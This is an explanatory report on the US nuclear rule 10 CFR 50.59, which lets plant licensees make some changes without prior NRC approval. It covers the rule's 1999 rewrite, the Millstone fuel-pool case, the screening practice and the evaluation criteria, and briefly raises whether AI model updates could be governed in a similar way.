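# Nuclear plant changes without prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59, and whether AI model updates could be governed the same way

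## What the rule allows and what a change is measured against

The US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.59), titled "Changes, tests, and experiments", lets a company that runs a nuclear power plant alter the plant without asking the government first, if the change stays within certain limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, sets those limits. The license holder, or licensee, decides whether a change falls within them, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of those decisions.

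The rule exists because a plant changes over the decades it operates. Pumps wear out, suppliers stop making parts, operators rewrite procedures, and engineers redo old calculations with newer software. If the agency had to approve every such change in advance, it would spend most of its time on trivia, but if it looked at none of them, it would eventually be overseeing a plant quite different from the one it had licensed. Someone therefore has to decide which changes need prior approval, and that requires a fixed reference to compare each change with. For most purposes, the reference is the plant's safety analysis report.

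### The license and the safety analysis report

The NRC licenses each plant against a body of requirements and written commitments called its licensing basis. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an inquiry by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes the main documents in it. The license gives permission to operate and incorporates the technical specifications, which set limits and operating conditions to protect the public, such as how long the reactor may keep running while a backup pump is out of service. Because the technical specifications are part of the license, only the NRC can change them.

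Far more of the detail is in the safety analysis report, which the licensee writes. It begins as a preliminary report supporting the application to build the plant, and the licensee later expands it into the final safety analysis report, which the rule calls the FSAR. The report describes the plant's equipment and the analyses meant to show that the plant would withstand a defined set of accidents. The NRC requires enough detail for its staff to judge whether the plant can run without undue risk to public health and safety, and its inspectors use the report as a reference for the rest of the plant's life.

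NRC regulations define the design bases as the specific functions a piece of equipment must perform, together with the values or ranges of values that the designers chose as bounds. For example, an emergency pump might have to deliver 500 gallons of water a minute within 30 seconds of a pipe break (the numbers are invented). Delivering the water is the function, and the 500 gallons a minute and the 30 seconds are the bounds. A closely related term, design function, covers what a piece of equipment must do for the safety analysis to hold.

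A licensee applies for a license amendment when it wants to change its license or make a plant change that 50.59 does not let it approve itself. NRC staff then review the request and write a safety evaluation giving the technical, safety and legal grounds for granting or refusing it. When the licensee can proceed under 50.59, the only comparable document is the licensee's own evaluation of the change.

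### A yardstick that moves

The safety analysis report goes out of date as the plant changes, so a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires licensees to update it periodically, in practice about every two years. A plant may make hundreds of changes between updates, however, so the written report can still lag behind the plant. For the purposes of the test, the rule, published online in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, therefore counts the report as already including every revision that has resulted from the licensee's own evaluations, and from the analyses behind license amendments, since the last update was submitted.

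Suppose the licensee fits a slower motor to the emergency pump in March, and the evaluation leads to a revision of the report. If the licensee wants to change the pump's power supply in June, it must compare that change with the plant as it was after the March change, even if the printed report still shows the old motor. This is sensible, because the June engineers need to know how the pump behaves now. It also means that each change is measured from where the last one ended, and the rule's text sets no separate limit on how far a series of permitted changes may take the plant from the design that the NRC first reviewed. How much this matters depends on how large each change may be.

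The convention also depends on keeping the safety analysis report up to date. At San Onofre, a California plant whose new steam generators failed in 2012, the licensee had made many changes to the steam generators over 25 years that the report did not reflect. A former senior regional official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that NRC regional staff had noticed this. Engineers who measure a new change against such a report may calculate correctly but still be using an inaccurate description of the plant.

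When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, it invited comments on whether to base the test on another set of requirements instead of the safety analysis report. Few people responded to that question (NRC, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments*, 1999), and the agency kept the report as the basis.

### What counts as a change

The rule covers changes to the facility or procedures as described in the safety analysis report, and tests or experiments that the report does not describe. It defines each of these phrases more broadly than a newcomer might expect.

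The rule defines "facility" more broadly than the word suggests. The term covers the equipment, its design and performance requirements, and the calculations that show it will do its job. A licensee can therefore change the facility without altering any equipment. If engineers replace the computer model that predicts the pressure after a pipe break, they have made a change under the rule and must test it. The NRC wrote the 1999 definitions partly to make this explicit. This makes sense because the NRC relied on those calculations when it accepted the plant, and a more lenient calculation can use up a safety margin just as a weaker pump can.

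Procedures include the actions that the analysis assumes operators will take and how quickly they will take them. If the report assumes that an operator closes a valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that puts the step at minute twenty is also a change. A test or experiment falls under the rule when it would run equipment outside the bounds of the design bases or in a way that conflicts with the analyses in the report.

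Under the rule, a modification, addition or removal counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will succeed. A new label on the pump housing, for example, would not count.

### The order of the test

The rule's logic fits in one sentence. The licensee may go ahead on its own authority only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria; otherwise it must obtain a license amendment first. In practice licensees follow guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization, which the NRC has accepted as a valid way to comply. Together, rule and guidance give roughly this sequence:

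1. The licensee checks whether another regulation has more specific criteria for this kind of change. If one does, that regulation applies and 50.59 does not.
2. It checks whether the change would require new technical specifications. If so, it needs an amendment, however harmless the change may be.
3. It carries out a screening, a short first check of whether the change could affect anything the safety analysis relies on. If it could not, the licensee may proceed.
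4. If the change does not pass the screening, the licensee writes an evaluation, which tests the change against the eight criteria. These concern more frequent accidents or malfunctions, worse consequences, new kinds of accident or malfunction, limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from approved methods of calculation.
5. If the change meets even one criterion, the licensee must apply for an amendment and wait. If it meets none, the licensee may proceed, and it keeps the written evaluation on file.

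Changes to the pump can leave this sequence at different points. The new label needs no review beyond the screening. A motor that takes longer to reach full speed, but still does so within the 30 seconds, may well need a full evaluation. If the technical specifications contained the 30-second limit and the new motor could not meet it, the licensee would need an amendment regardless of the eight criteria.

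The rule has no step at which the licensee may weigh gains against losses, so a modification that makes one accident much rarer but another slightly too likely still needs approval. The industry therefore has to seek license amendments for some changes that are improvements overall, but a licensee can never decide alone that reducing one risk justifies increasing another.

In comments on the 1999 revision, some licensees objected to having to get approval first, because large modifications can take months or years to install. They proposed to install and test new equipment while the NRC reviewed it, and to wait for approval only before using it. The NRC agreed, provided that installing and testing do not themselves violate a technical specification or meet one of the criteria, and that the licensee carries the commercial risk. If the NRC rejects the modification, the licensee has to revise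 it or go without the benefit it paid for.

### Who must review, as opposed to what is safe

Section 50.59 determines who has to review a change before it is made, while other requirements address whether the change is safe. The industry guidance describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review and says it is not the final determination of safety. People often misread the rule as a safety test, and until 1999 its own wording encouraged this by calling a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term to separate, in its words, "a determination of safety" from "a determination of the need for NRC approval".

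Whether a change is safe does not determine whether it needs an amendment, so even a perfectly safe change may need one. Advances in computing allow more accurate safety analyses than the older methods do, yet a licensee may need an amendment simply because the better tool departs from the method in its safety analysis report. The NRC itself now makes this complaint, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

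The opposite case, in which a licensee answers every 50.59 question correctly and still installs a bad design, is more worrying. It can happen because the questions do not test the licensee's engineering. Other requirements are meant to catch bad designs, chiefly the quality assurance rules, which require a licensee to verify that a design is adequate. After the San Onofre failure, the NRC's main finding against the plant was that the licensee had violated design control requirements by not verifying how the new steam generators would stand up to flow and vibration. A senior NRC manager told the Office of the Inspector General that 50.59 inspections aim to establish whether licensees apply the rule properly and reach the right conclusion about the need for approval, not to find design flaws.

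So a licensee's finding that it needs no amendment is weak evidence that a change will work. The finding means that, according to the licensee's analysis, the change leaves the basis for the license similar enough that the NRC doesn't need to review the change beforehand. If that analysis is wrong, the finding may be wrong too.

### How often licensees use it

The Office of the Inspector General estimated that licensees performed about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. Those figures date from 2014, so they are a better guide to the ratio of screenings to evaluations than to current numbers.

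There was about one evaluation for every 95 screenings, which works out to roughly 500 evaluations a year nationwide. The rule's text focuses mostly on the eight criteria, but almost no changes are evaluated against them. About 99 decisions in 100 ended at screening, the short first check, so a change screened out by mistake would never be formally compared with the criteria.

The rule also lets licensees make large changes without prior approval. A steam generator is a heat exchanger that can be as tall as a six-story building and weigh more than 600 tons, and its tubes form part of the barrier between the reactor's radioactive water and the outside world. Of the 65 plants that use steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 between 1989 and the time of the inquiry, and six had done so after a license amendment. Size is not among the rule's criteria, so a licensee may replace a steam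 generator on its own authority if the new one does what the safety analysis needs it to do. Changing even one number in the technical specifications, however, always requires NRC approval.

### The rule's age and its possible next version

The federal government issued 50.59 in 1962 to let licensees make certain changes without prior approval. In 1968 it revised some of the criteria for when a licensee needed approval.

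The test has stayed largely the same since the 1999 rewrite, but it may soon change. In July 2026, the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, under an executive order that directs the agency to overhaul its regulations. The proposal includes two amendments to 50.59. One would let licensees use numerical risk estimates to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally. The other would let them change some calculation methods without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable program for checking how far their models can be trusted. Both would widen the range of changes that licensees can approve themselves.

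Comments on the proposal closed on August 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's planning pages, lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The proposal was still pending in late October 2026. That month the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, a separate rule on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

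AI developers face a similar sorting problem with each model update. A model update here means any change to a deployed AI system, including changes to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, tools or safeguards. The question is whether a rule like 50.59 could let developers decide for themselves which updates need new safety review.

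## Why the test was rewritten in 1999

Until the 1999 revision, a licensee needed NRC approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change did so if it met any one of these conditions:

- The probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the licensee had analyzed in its safety analysis report "may be increased".
- The change might make possible an accident or malfunction of a different type.
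- The change reduced a margin of safety on which a technical specification rested.

The wording dated from the 1960s. According to the NRC's 1998 proposal to revise the rule, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, set the threshold very low because it knew so little at the time. By the 1990s the NRC and the industry no longer agreed on where that threshold lay.

### "May be increased"

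Suppose a licensee replaces a pump with a newer model, and its engineers can find no difference in how often the two fail. The chance of a malfunction has probably not increased, but nobody can rule out an increase, so under the rule's wording it "may" have increased. NRC staff read the rule this way in a 1997 draft, *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (NUREG-1606). They held that a change required approval if it caused any increase, "however slight", or if there was any doubt about whether it had. To avoid needing approval, a licensee therefore had to prove that no increase was possible, even when it had no reason to expect one.

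The industry had followed a less strict standard since 1989, when it issued a guide called NSAC-125. The guide let a licensee treat a change in probability as no increase if the change was too small or too uncertain for anyone to reasonably conclude that the probability had changed. In some cases, it also let a licensee proceed when the calculated radiation dose from an accident rose above the figure in its safety analysis report.

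The NRC neither endorsed nor rejected NSAC-125, and many licensees based their change programs on it for most of a decade. Thompson (1997) sent draft guidance to the agency's commissioners in a staff paper, *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*. He called the process in NSAC-125 generally sound and reported that licensees' evaluations had improved since they began using it. But the staff could not endorse NSAC-125 because parts of it contradicted the text of the regulation, and Thompson warned that licensees who followed its advice on consequences could face enforcement.

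The condition about margins was no clearer, since the regulations never defined a margin of safety. Suppose an analysis predicts a peak pressure of 40 units after a pipe break, the NRC has accepted anything up to 50, and a change raises the prediction to 43 (the numbers are invented). The change reduces the margin if the margin starts at the old prediction, but not if it starts at the accepted limit. In 1997 the NRC staff said that only exceeding the limit counted as a reduction, but that where the NRC had never stated a limit, the licensee's own calculated value became the limit. Under that reading, whether a rise from 40 to 43 needed approval could depend on whether an NRC reviewer had written down a limit decades earlier.

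### Millstone

The NRC had to deal with all this because of a case at Millstone, a three-reactor station that Northeast Utilities ran in Waterford, Connecticut.

When a plant shuts down to refuel, workers move used fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. The fuel gives off heat, most of it in the first days, so the load on the pool's cooling system depends on how much fuel goes in and how soon. The safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1 covered two cases. In the normal case, part of the core went into the pool 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the abnormal case, the whole core went in after 250 hours, and the shutdown cooling system was also needed.

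According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), workers began unloading the full core before the 250 hours were up in ten refueling outages between 1974 and 1991. In seven of the ten, they started before 150 hours. The licensee wrote no 50.59 evaluation for the early unloading, and from 1980 it connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool without a written procedure. A March 1996 cover story in Time reported that one unloading began 65 hours after shutdown. It also reported that cutting the wait saved about two weeks per refueling, at a time when replacement power cost the company $500,000 a day.

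George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, found the problem in March 1992 while looking up a heat figure he needed to order a replacement part. That June he wrote a memo calling the pool an unreviewed safety question. According to Time, his supervisors denied the problem for 18 months, and the consultants they hired to prove him wrong ended up agreeing with him. The NRC thought the company had been slow but found no violation, because the plant had unloaded no fuel while the company studied the question, and the company reported the matter once its contractor had finished the analysis.

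But the report the company filed in October 1993 was defective. It described a hypothetical unloading that began at 150 hours and omitted the dates of at least seven outages in which the plant had started unloading earlier. Galatis went to the NRC himself in 1994. In August 1995 he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the agency, alleging that the company had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years. They also asked the NRC to refuse a license amendment the company wanted for its refueling practices. Taylor (1996) told the commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* that the NRC had granted the amendment in November 1995 after making its own assessment of the plant's cooling.

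The NRC concluded in 1999 that the violation was starting to unload the core too early, not the routine unloading of full cores, which Time and other press accounts had treated as the offense. The safety analysis report called a full unloading "abnormal", but the agency could not read that word as a promise to do it rarely, and it encouraged the practice at plants generally to reduce risk during shutdowns. The early starts caused no actual harm, and the pool never exceeded its design temperature, although in most of these outages the heat was more than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove.

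NRC staff had known for years that Millstone unloaded full cores; the company had told them at a meeting in 1988. In an NRC letter of November 1995, the agency's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, reported the findings of its Office of the Inspector General. Regional staff knew of the practice but said they had not realized that it departed from the normal case in the safety analysis report, and headquarters staff had missed opportunities to look into it. The Inspector General found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company. Sam Gejdenson, a U.S. representative from Connecticut, pointed the NRC to another finding, that inspectors had often assumed Millstone could unload full cores because they had seen other plants do it. A safety analysis report is useful as a standard only if somebody compares the plant with it, and at Millstone neither the company nor the NRC had done so.

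When the NRC surveyed the rest of the industry, it found that nine other sites, with fifteen reactors in total, had to change their unloading practices or the documents that governed them.

By the spring of 1996 all three Millstone reactors were idle, though not all because of the fuel pool. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Callan, 1997) describes the sequence of shutdowns. Unit 1 had stopped for a planned refueling in November 1995, and the NRC then required the company to explain, before restarting it, how it would keep to its license. Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 because debris might have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 followed in March because of faulty isolation valves. In June the NRC put the whole station in a category that required the commissioners' authorization before any reactor could restart. The commissioners voted on Unit 3's restart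 in June 1998. The company permanently closed Unit 1 that July without having restarted it.

In December 1997, NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) set the fine at $2.1 million. Of that, $1 million was for failing to fix problems that the company's own staff had often already found. Another $500,000 was for engineering failures, including design changes made without adequate safety evaluations and a safety analysis report that the company had not kept up to date. The NRC did not issue a separate fine for the early unloading, because most of those violations were too old and it considered that the earlier penalty, two years of shutdown and a nearly complete change of management had dealt with the causes.

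### From Millstone to a new rule

Millstone is a poor illustration of the problem with the words "may be increased", because the company never evaluated its early unloading, so the height of the threshold made no difference. But the case led Jackson to order a re-examination of the whole 50.59 process, and the staff who carried it out encountered the old disagreement about wording. That disagreement now mattered more to licensees, because in October 1996 the NRC revised its enforcement policy to deal with plants that had departed from their safety analysis reports, and included guidance on increasing sanctions.

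With the 1997 draft guidance, the staff tried to settle the disagreement without changing the rule. The attempt failed, as the staff seem to have half expected. In NUREG-1606 they conceded that a negligible increase could not have affected the original decision to license a plant, but said the rule's wording required them to count it anyway. Thompson was already raising the possibility of rewriting the rule to allow negligible increases. When the NRC asked for public comment on the draft, many commenters strongly opposed the staff's positions, and the agency concluded that guidance alone could not resolve some of the issues.

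In March 1998 the commissioners approved a rewrite, and the NRC published its proposal that October. The debate over how much licensees should be able to approve themselves was largely between the NRC and the licensees. Of the 60 organizations and individuals that commented, 35 were utilities with power reactors, and most of the others were suppliers, law firms or industry bodies. Only six were private individuals. Forty commenters endorsed the position of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which by then had updated NSAC-125 under the name NEI 96-07. A few wanted the NRC to keep the existing rule and endorse that guide.

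### What the NRC repaired

The final rule of October 1999 replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". A change now needed review only if it *would* cause such an increase, not merely if it *might*. Licensees could therefore make changes that caused a small increase without prior approval.

The NRC justified this by pointing to how it had licensed the plants. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into rough classes, such as those likely to occur more than once in a plant's life and those not likely to occur at all. They had generally assumed that equipment would fail and examined how the design coped, without estimating how likely the failures were. A slight shift in probability could not have changed a decision made that coarsely. This argument is convincing for a single change but weaker for a long series of them. In the 1998 proposal, the NRC acknowledged that too high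 a threshold could erode safety margins, particularly when several changes combined. It therefore kept "minimal" well below "significant". Under the regulations, if an amendment involves a significant increase, any public hearing must finish before the NRC can grant it.

The commissioners had directed that "minimal" mean more than "negligible", but how much more was harder to define. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, reported that nobody could tell the two apart in practice without numbers, and that the staff had tried and failed to find a figure that would suit every accident and malfunction. The NRC accepted the industry's "negligible" standard as one way of complying, while acknowledging that the rule permitted somewhat more. Apart from the numerical thresholds for some criteria, the first effect of the new wording was therefore to legalize what many licensees had been doing since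 1989.

The NRC replaced the condition about margins of safety with separate criteria for the barriers that hold in radioactive material and for methods of calculation. The Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested this approach in its comments.

The NRC also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because some licensees had reasoned that a change they found to be safe raised no safety question and so needed no approval. By that reasoning, no change would ever go to the NRC, because a licensee must already be satisfied that a change is safe before it applies 50.59. Commenters generally welcomed the deletion, which did not change any legal duty. Many plants had the old phrase in their technical specifications, and the NRC let them keep it until they next had reason to amend those pages.

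The last main revision added a definition of "change", which the old rule lacked. Licensees and the NRC had disagreed about whether revising a calculation counted as a change if nobody touched the equipment. The 1999 definitions kept licensees from getting around the test in a way the NRC described in the final rule. If revising a calculation did not count, a licensee could first adopt a more lenient analysis and write the result into its safety analysis report. It could then make a physical change that would have needed approval under the old analysis but passed under the new one.

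One commenter wanted the rule to apply only to changes that a licensee proposes, which would have excluded plants that do not match their safety analysis reports. The NRC declined to add this limit. A licensee whose plant differs from its report can therefore be in violation even if nobody decided to change anything.

The NRC did give way on trivial changes. Its 1998 draft had defined a change as any "modification, addition, or removal", and utilities objected that they would have to write an evaluation for even the smallest addition to a plant or procedure. The agency therefore added the limit tied to design functions, which gave screening a basis in the text of the rule.

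## Screening out changes that cannot affect safety functions

A plant change begins as engineering work. If a supplier stops making a valve, for example, an engineer picks a replacement and assembles a design change package with drawings, specifications, calculations, test requirements and any new procedures. The package must show that the replacement is safe and will work. The licensee then uses 50.59 to determine whether the NRC must approve the change first.

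Most licensees do this by following NEI 96-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute rewrote to fit the 1999 rule. The institute sent the NRC a near-final draft, *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), in February 2000. The NRC endorsed the finished version that November in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.187. The rule took effect only in March 2001 because the NRC had tied its start date to this guidance. A licensee may use a different method if the NRC finds it acceptable.

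### Changes that never reach screening

The first step, applicability, removes changes that fall under a more specific regulation, such as changes to security plans, emergency plans and quality assurance programs. The industry guide also excludes administrative procedures, such as those for shift staffing and training, and purely editorial corrections to the safety analysis report.

Fire protection is the most awkward case. Many licenses contain a standard condition that lets the licensee change its fire protection program without approval, as long as the plant could still shut down safely in a fire. Licensees once had to apply 50.59 to these changes as well, which caused confusion about which test governed. The guide now has them apply only the license condition, although the rule's text exempts only changes that other *regulations* control. The NRC accepted this. Vietti-Cook (2000), in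 *Staff Requirements*, recorded that the commissioners approved the regulatory guide without further revision on fire protection, after the agency had dealt with a formal dissent from within its staff. Licensees must still apply 50.59 to any effect unrelated to fire. For example, if a new fire wall blocked cooling air to a pump, the licensee would have to screen the loss of cooling.

Maintenance is also excluded at this step, because it returns equipment to its original design. The work often requires temporary alterations to the plant, such as putting up scaffolding, hanging lead shielding on pipes or disconnecting wires. A separate regulation, the maintenance rule, requires the licensee to assess the risk of such work, so 50.59 does not apply. But if the licensee expects a temporary alteration to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, the guide calls for applying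 50.59 beforehand, as for a permanent change. The same applies to a workaround that compensates for broken equipment. For doubtful cases, the agency's instructions to its inspectors, NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), offer a test: whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterward.

The licensee may have to divide one project between several processes. In an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a modification adds piping and changes the settings at which a protection system acts. If those settings are in the technical specifications, the licensee needs a license amendment to change them and applies 50.59 to the rest.

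### What the screener looks for

The licensee screens each remaining change by asking whether it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will succeed. The way the plant performs a function includes the order of the operators' steps and whether a person or an automatic system starts the action. Removing equipment, which includes abandoning it in place or no longer relying on it to meet a requirement, can also be a change.

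Screening then depends on what counts as a design function. In May 2000 the industry proposed a definition in comments to the NRC, which Byrne forwarded for a South Carolina utility in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095* (2000). The proposal defined a design function as one that the safety analysis report describes and the safety analyses credit, or one that supports or affects a credited function. An analysis credits a function if the analysis's results would be in question without that function. The term includes the conditions under which the equipment must work, such as how fast it must respond and how much heat it must withstand.

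The definition also covers equipment that is not classed as safety equipment. In some plants, a turbine bypass system can relieve certain pressure surges before the main safety valves have to open. The safety analyses rely on the valves and usually not on the bypass. The industry still agreed that a change that made the bypass worse at relieving these surges should get a full evaluation, because the bypass affects how often the plant needs the valves. Equipment whose failure could start an accident is covered for a similar reason.

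A screener therefore has to trace effects beyond the part being replaced. The safety analysis report covers the diesel generator but may not mention a relay inside it, so the screener considers how the new relay would affect the generator. Extra heat load on an ordinary heat exchanger could leave too little cooling for safety equipment on the same system. The NRC warned its inspectors that a licensee who screens by searching the report for a component's name could miss such indirect effects.

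### Why direction matters and size does not

Licensees evaluate a change only if its effect on one of those three things is adverse. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, a change is adverse if it reduces the capability, performance, qualification or reliability of equipment, judged by whether the equipment can still do what its design function requires. A change is also adverse if it takes the plant outside the bounds of its existing safety analyses.

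Licensees can screen out improvements because most of the eight criteria concern adverse effects: more likely accidents or malfunctions, worse consequences, or new kinds of either. Greater pump reliability cannot cause any of these. If a change has both good and bad effects, the licensee must evaluate it.

The guide makes exceptions for two criteria that do not fit this reasoning. One applies whenever a change would exceed or *alter* a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, so a licensee must evaluate even a change that tightens such a limit. The other concerns methods of calculation, and the guide treats a switch to a different method as adverse whatever result the new method gives.

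Under the industry's 2000 wording, a licensee that replaces the basic means of performing a function should also treat the change as adverse, as a precaution, without debating whether the new means is better. Examples include having an operator perform an action that was automatic, automating a manual action, and replacing analog controls with digital ones.

If a change makes a design function even slightly worse, the screener must send it on for evaluation. There, the licensee decides whether the harm is minimal by answering the criteria in writing. If screeners could dismiss small effects themselves, they would be applying the "minimal" standard informally, and the NRC would receive no summary of the result.

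The NRC also expects an evaluation if the licensee cannot conclude that a change has no adverse effect. This resembles the "may be increased" wording used before the 1999 revision, but under that wording a licensee that was unsure could need NRC approval for the change. A licensee that is unsure at screening only has to write its own evaluation.

### One valve, two outcomes

Suppose the valve that the supplier no longer makes is meant to seal off a pipe after a break. The safety analysis report assumes that it is shut within 10 seconds of the break, and the old valve takes six. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

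In the first version, the replacement takes nine seconds. The screener finds the 10-second figure in the report and sees, without any new calculation, that the analysis remains valid. The screener also checks that the new valve is as reliable as the old one, seals as tightly, withstands the same earthquake and draws no more power from the emergency supply. If so, the change screens out, and the licensee can install the valve.

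In the second version, the replacement valve takes 12 seconds to close. The engineers rerun the safety analysis and find that slightly more radioactive material would escape, but the dose to the public would stay far below the legal limit. The change still needs an evaluation because the valve no longer does what the report says it must do, and because the engineers needed a new analysis to show the result was acceptable. They can use that analysis in the evaluation, which may well conclude that the increase is minimal and that the licensee can proceed without prior NRC approval.

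In a similar example from the industry, a plant's analysis depends on an emergency diesel generator supplying power within 12 seconds. A new relay that delays the start from 10 seconds to 12 screens out, but one that delays it to 13 does not. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2021), the third revision of the regulatory guide, warns licensees to check that an example fits their circumstances before relying on it.

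A licensee may update an analysis even when a change is not adverse. If better filters in the control room's ventilation lower the dose that operators would receive in an accident, the licensee may recalculate the dose to record the improvement and still screen the change out. When worse filters raise the dose, the licensee must recalculate it to make sure that the plant still meets the limit, and the change needs an evaluation.

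In all these cases the screener compares the new equipment with what the analysis assumes, not with how the old equipment performed. The nine-second valve is three seconds slower than the one it replaces, so it uses up three of the four seconds of slack without any evaluation. This is defensible, since the NRC accepted the plant on the assumption that the valve takes 10 seconds. But the slack may also have protected the plant against errors in the analysis, and screening does not track how much of it is left.

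A slower motor on an emergency pump might meet its time limit but still need an evaluation for another reason, such as starting less reliably.

### Grouping and separating changes

Licensees often make several changes at once and might want to offset an adverse one with a beneficial one. For example, a licensee might install the 12-second valve along with a new sensor that detects a pipe break three seconds sooner. Together they would seal the pipe in nine seconds, within the assumed time.

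Under the NRC's inspection guidance, the licensee may review the two changes as one only if they depend on each other and cannot be separated for functional reasons, as when the new valve works only with the new sensor. If the licensee is just installing both during the same shutdown, it must review them separately, and the slow valve needs an evaluation. The NRC does not want licensees to use a change that adds safety margin to avoid its review of another change. Licensees must also review a new calculation method separately from any change to equipment.

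This limit on grouping probably restricts licensees less when they make changes one after another. If the licensee had installed the faster sensor a year earlier, the engineers screening the valve change could count the three seconds, because they would start from the plant as previous changes left it. The Nuclear Energy Institute does tell licensees to track simultaneous changes that affect the same equipment, so that engineers screening one change do not overlook another.

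### When a screening is wrong

The licensee keeps a record of each screened-out change. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016), the recorded reasons must be as detailed as the safety significance of the change warrants. The licensee sends the NRC summaries only of the changes it evaluates, but a screened-out change may still appear in the next update of the safety analysis report. When a plant replaces one type of drain valve with another, for instance, the NRC might receive a corrected description of the valve but not the reasons for skipping the evaluation.

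The audit shows why screening errors matter. NRC staff estimated that a site applied for an amendment because of the eight criteria alone only about once in 10 years. At 475 screenings and five evaluations a year, a site with one reactor would complete about 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations for every such amendment. If the licensee wrongly screens out the one change that needed an amendment, nobody applies the criteria to it.

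In the comments that Byrne forwarded, the industry argued that evaluating a change with no adverse effect on a design function would be wasted effort, because such a change "cannot meet the criteria for requiring prior NRC approval". The logic is sound, given the exceptions for barrier limits and calculation methods, but it applies only to changes that licensees have screened correctly. A screener works from the engineers' package, so if the engineers have overlooked an effect, the screener is likely to overlook it too. An evaluation uses the same package and could repeat the mistake, but it requires someone to consider what would happen if the new equipment failed, and it produces a summary for the NRC.

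NRC staff had proposed a stricter screen in an April 2000 draft of the regulatory guide, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2000). Licensees would have had to evaluate any change affecting a function described in the safety analysis report, even if the analyses did not credit that function. They would also have had to evaluate any change for which engineers needed an assessment or a new analysis to tell whether an effect was adverse. The industry objected that this second requirement would abolish screening in practice, because engineers assess almost every change in some way.

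The staff's worry was reasonable, because screeners are most likely to make mistakes on changes whose effects are hard to judge. But the industry was right about the workload. If licensees had to evaluate even a tenth of the changes they now screen out, the number of evaluations would rise roughly tenfold. The industry kept its narrower definition of a design function and offered a compromise on the second point, requiring an evaluation if engineers must rerun the safety analyses to show that the plant still meets its requirements. The NRC then endorsed the revised guide without the staff's two conditions.

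Inspection is therefore the main outside check. The audit describes a licensee that installed a device to protect its plant from flooding and screened the change out, although the device could affect equipment for safely shutting down the reactor. NRC inspectors later read the screening records and agreed with the licensee. But inspectors look at only a sample of screenings, and NRC staff told the auditors that NEI 96-07 was difficult for less experienced inspectors and had too few examples of violations. The NRC branch responsible for the 50.59 process disagreed, calling it the best-written guidance on the rule.

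## The eight criteria and the size of a minimal increase

The eight criteria that a licensee applies in an evaluation run from (i) to (viii) in the rule's text, as published in eCFR. They fall into four pairs:

| Criteria | The licensee needs an amendment if the change would | Room for small effects |
|---|---|---|
| (i) and (ii) | make an accident more frequent, or a malfunction of important equipment more likely | Up to a minimal increase |
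| (iii) and (iv) | worsen the consequences of an accident or of a malfunction | Up to a minimal increase |
| (v) and (vi) | create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result | None |
| (vii) and (viii) | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or depart from a method of evaluation in the safety analysis report | None for limits, a little for methods |

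An accident in this sense is an event the plant must be able to withstand, such as a pipe break or a dropped fuel assembly. A malfunction is equipment failing to perform its design function, such as a pump not starting. The licensee applies each criterion separately, so a gain under one cannot offset a loss under another.

The rule does not define "minimal", so the word's working meaning comes from the explanation the NRC published with the 1999 rule and from the industry guide, NEI 96-07.

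### More frequent accidents and likelier malfunctions

The licensee usually relies on engineering judgment for the first two criteria. The NRC's 1999 notice does not require a calculation, and the agency chose "likelihood" for malfunctions because the word suggests a qualitative judgment. An increase counts against a change only if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change.

Judgment has some fixed limits, however. One comes from the safety analysis report, which assigns each accident to a rough frequency class. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's February 2000 draft of the guide, an increase is more than minimal if it moves an accident into a more frequent class. An increase within a class may also be more than minimal, because the classes are so broad that an accident could become several times more frequent without leaving its class.

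Engineering codes and standards also limit what a licensee can change without approval. A change that would raise the stress in a pipe above what the code allows needs approval, however unlikely the pipe is to fail. The same applies to a change that leaves fewer backup systems or makes them more alike or less independent of each other.

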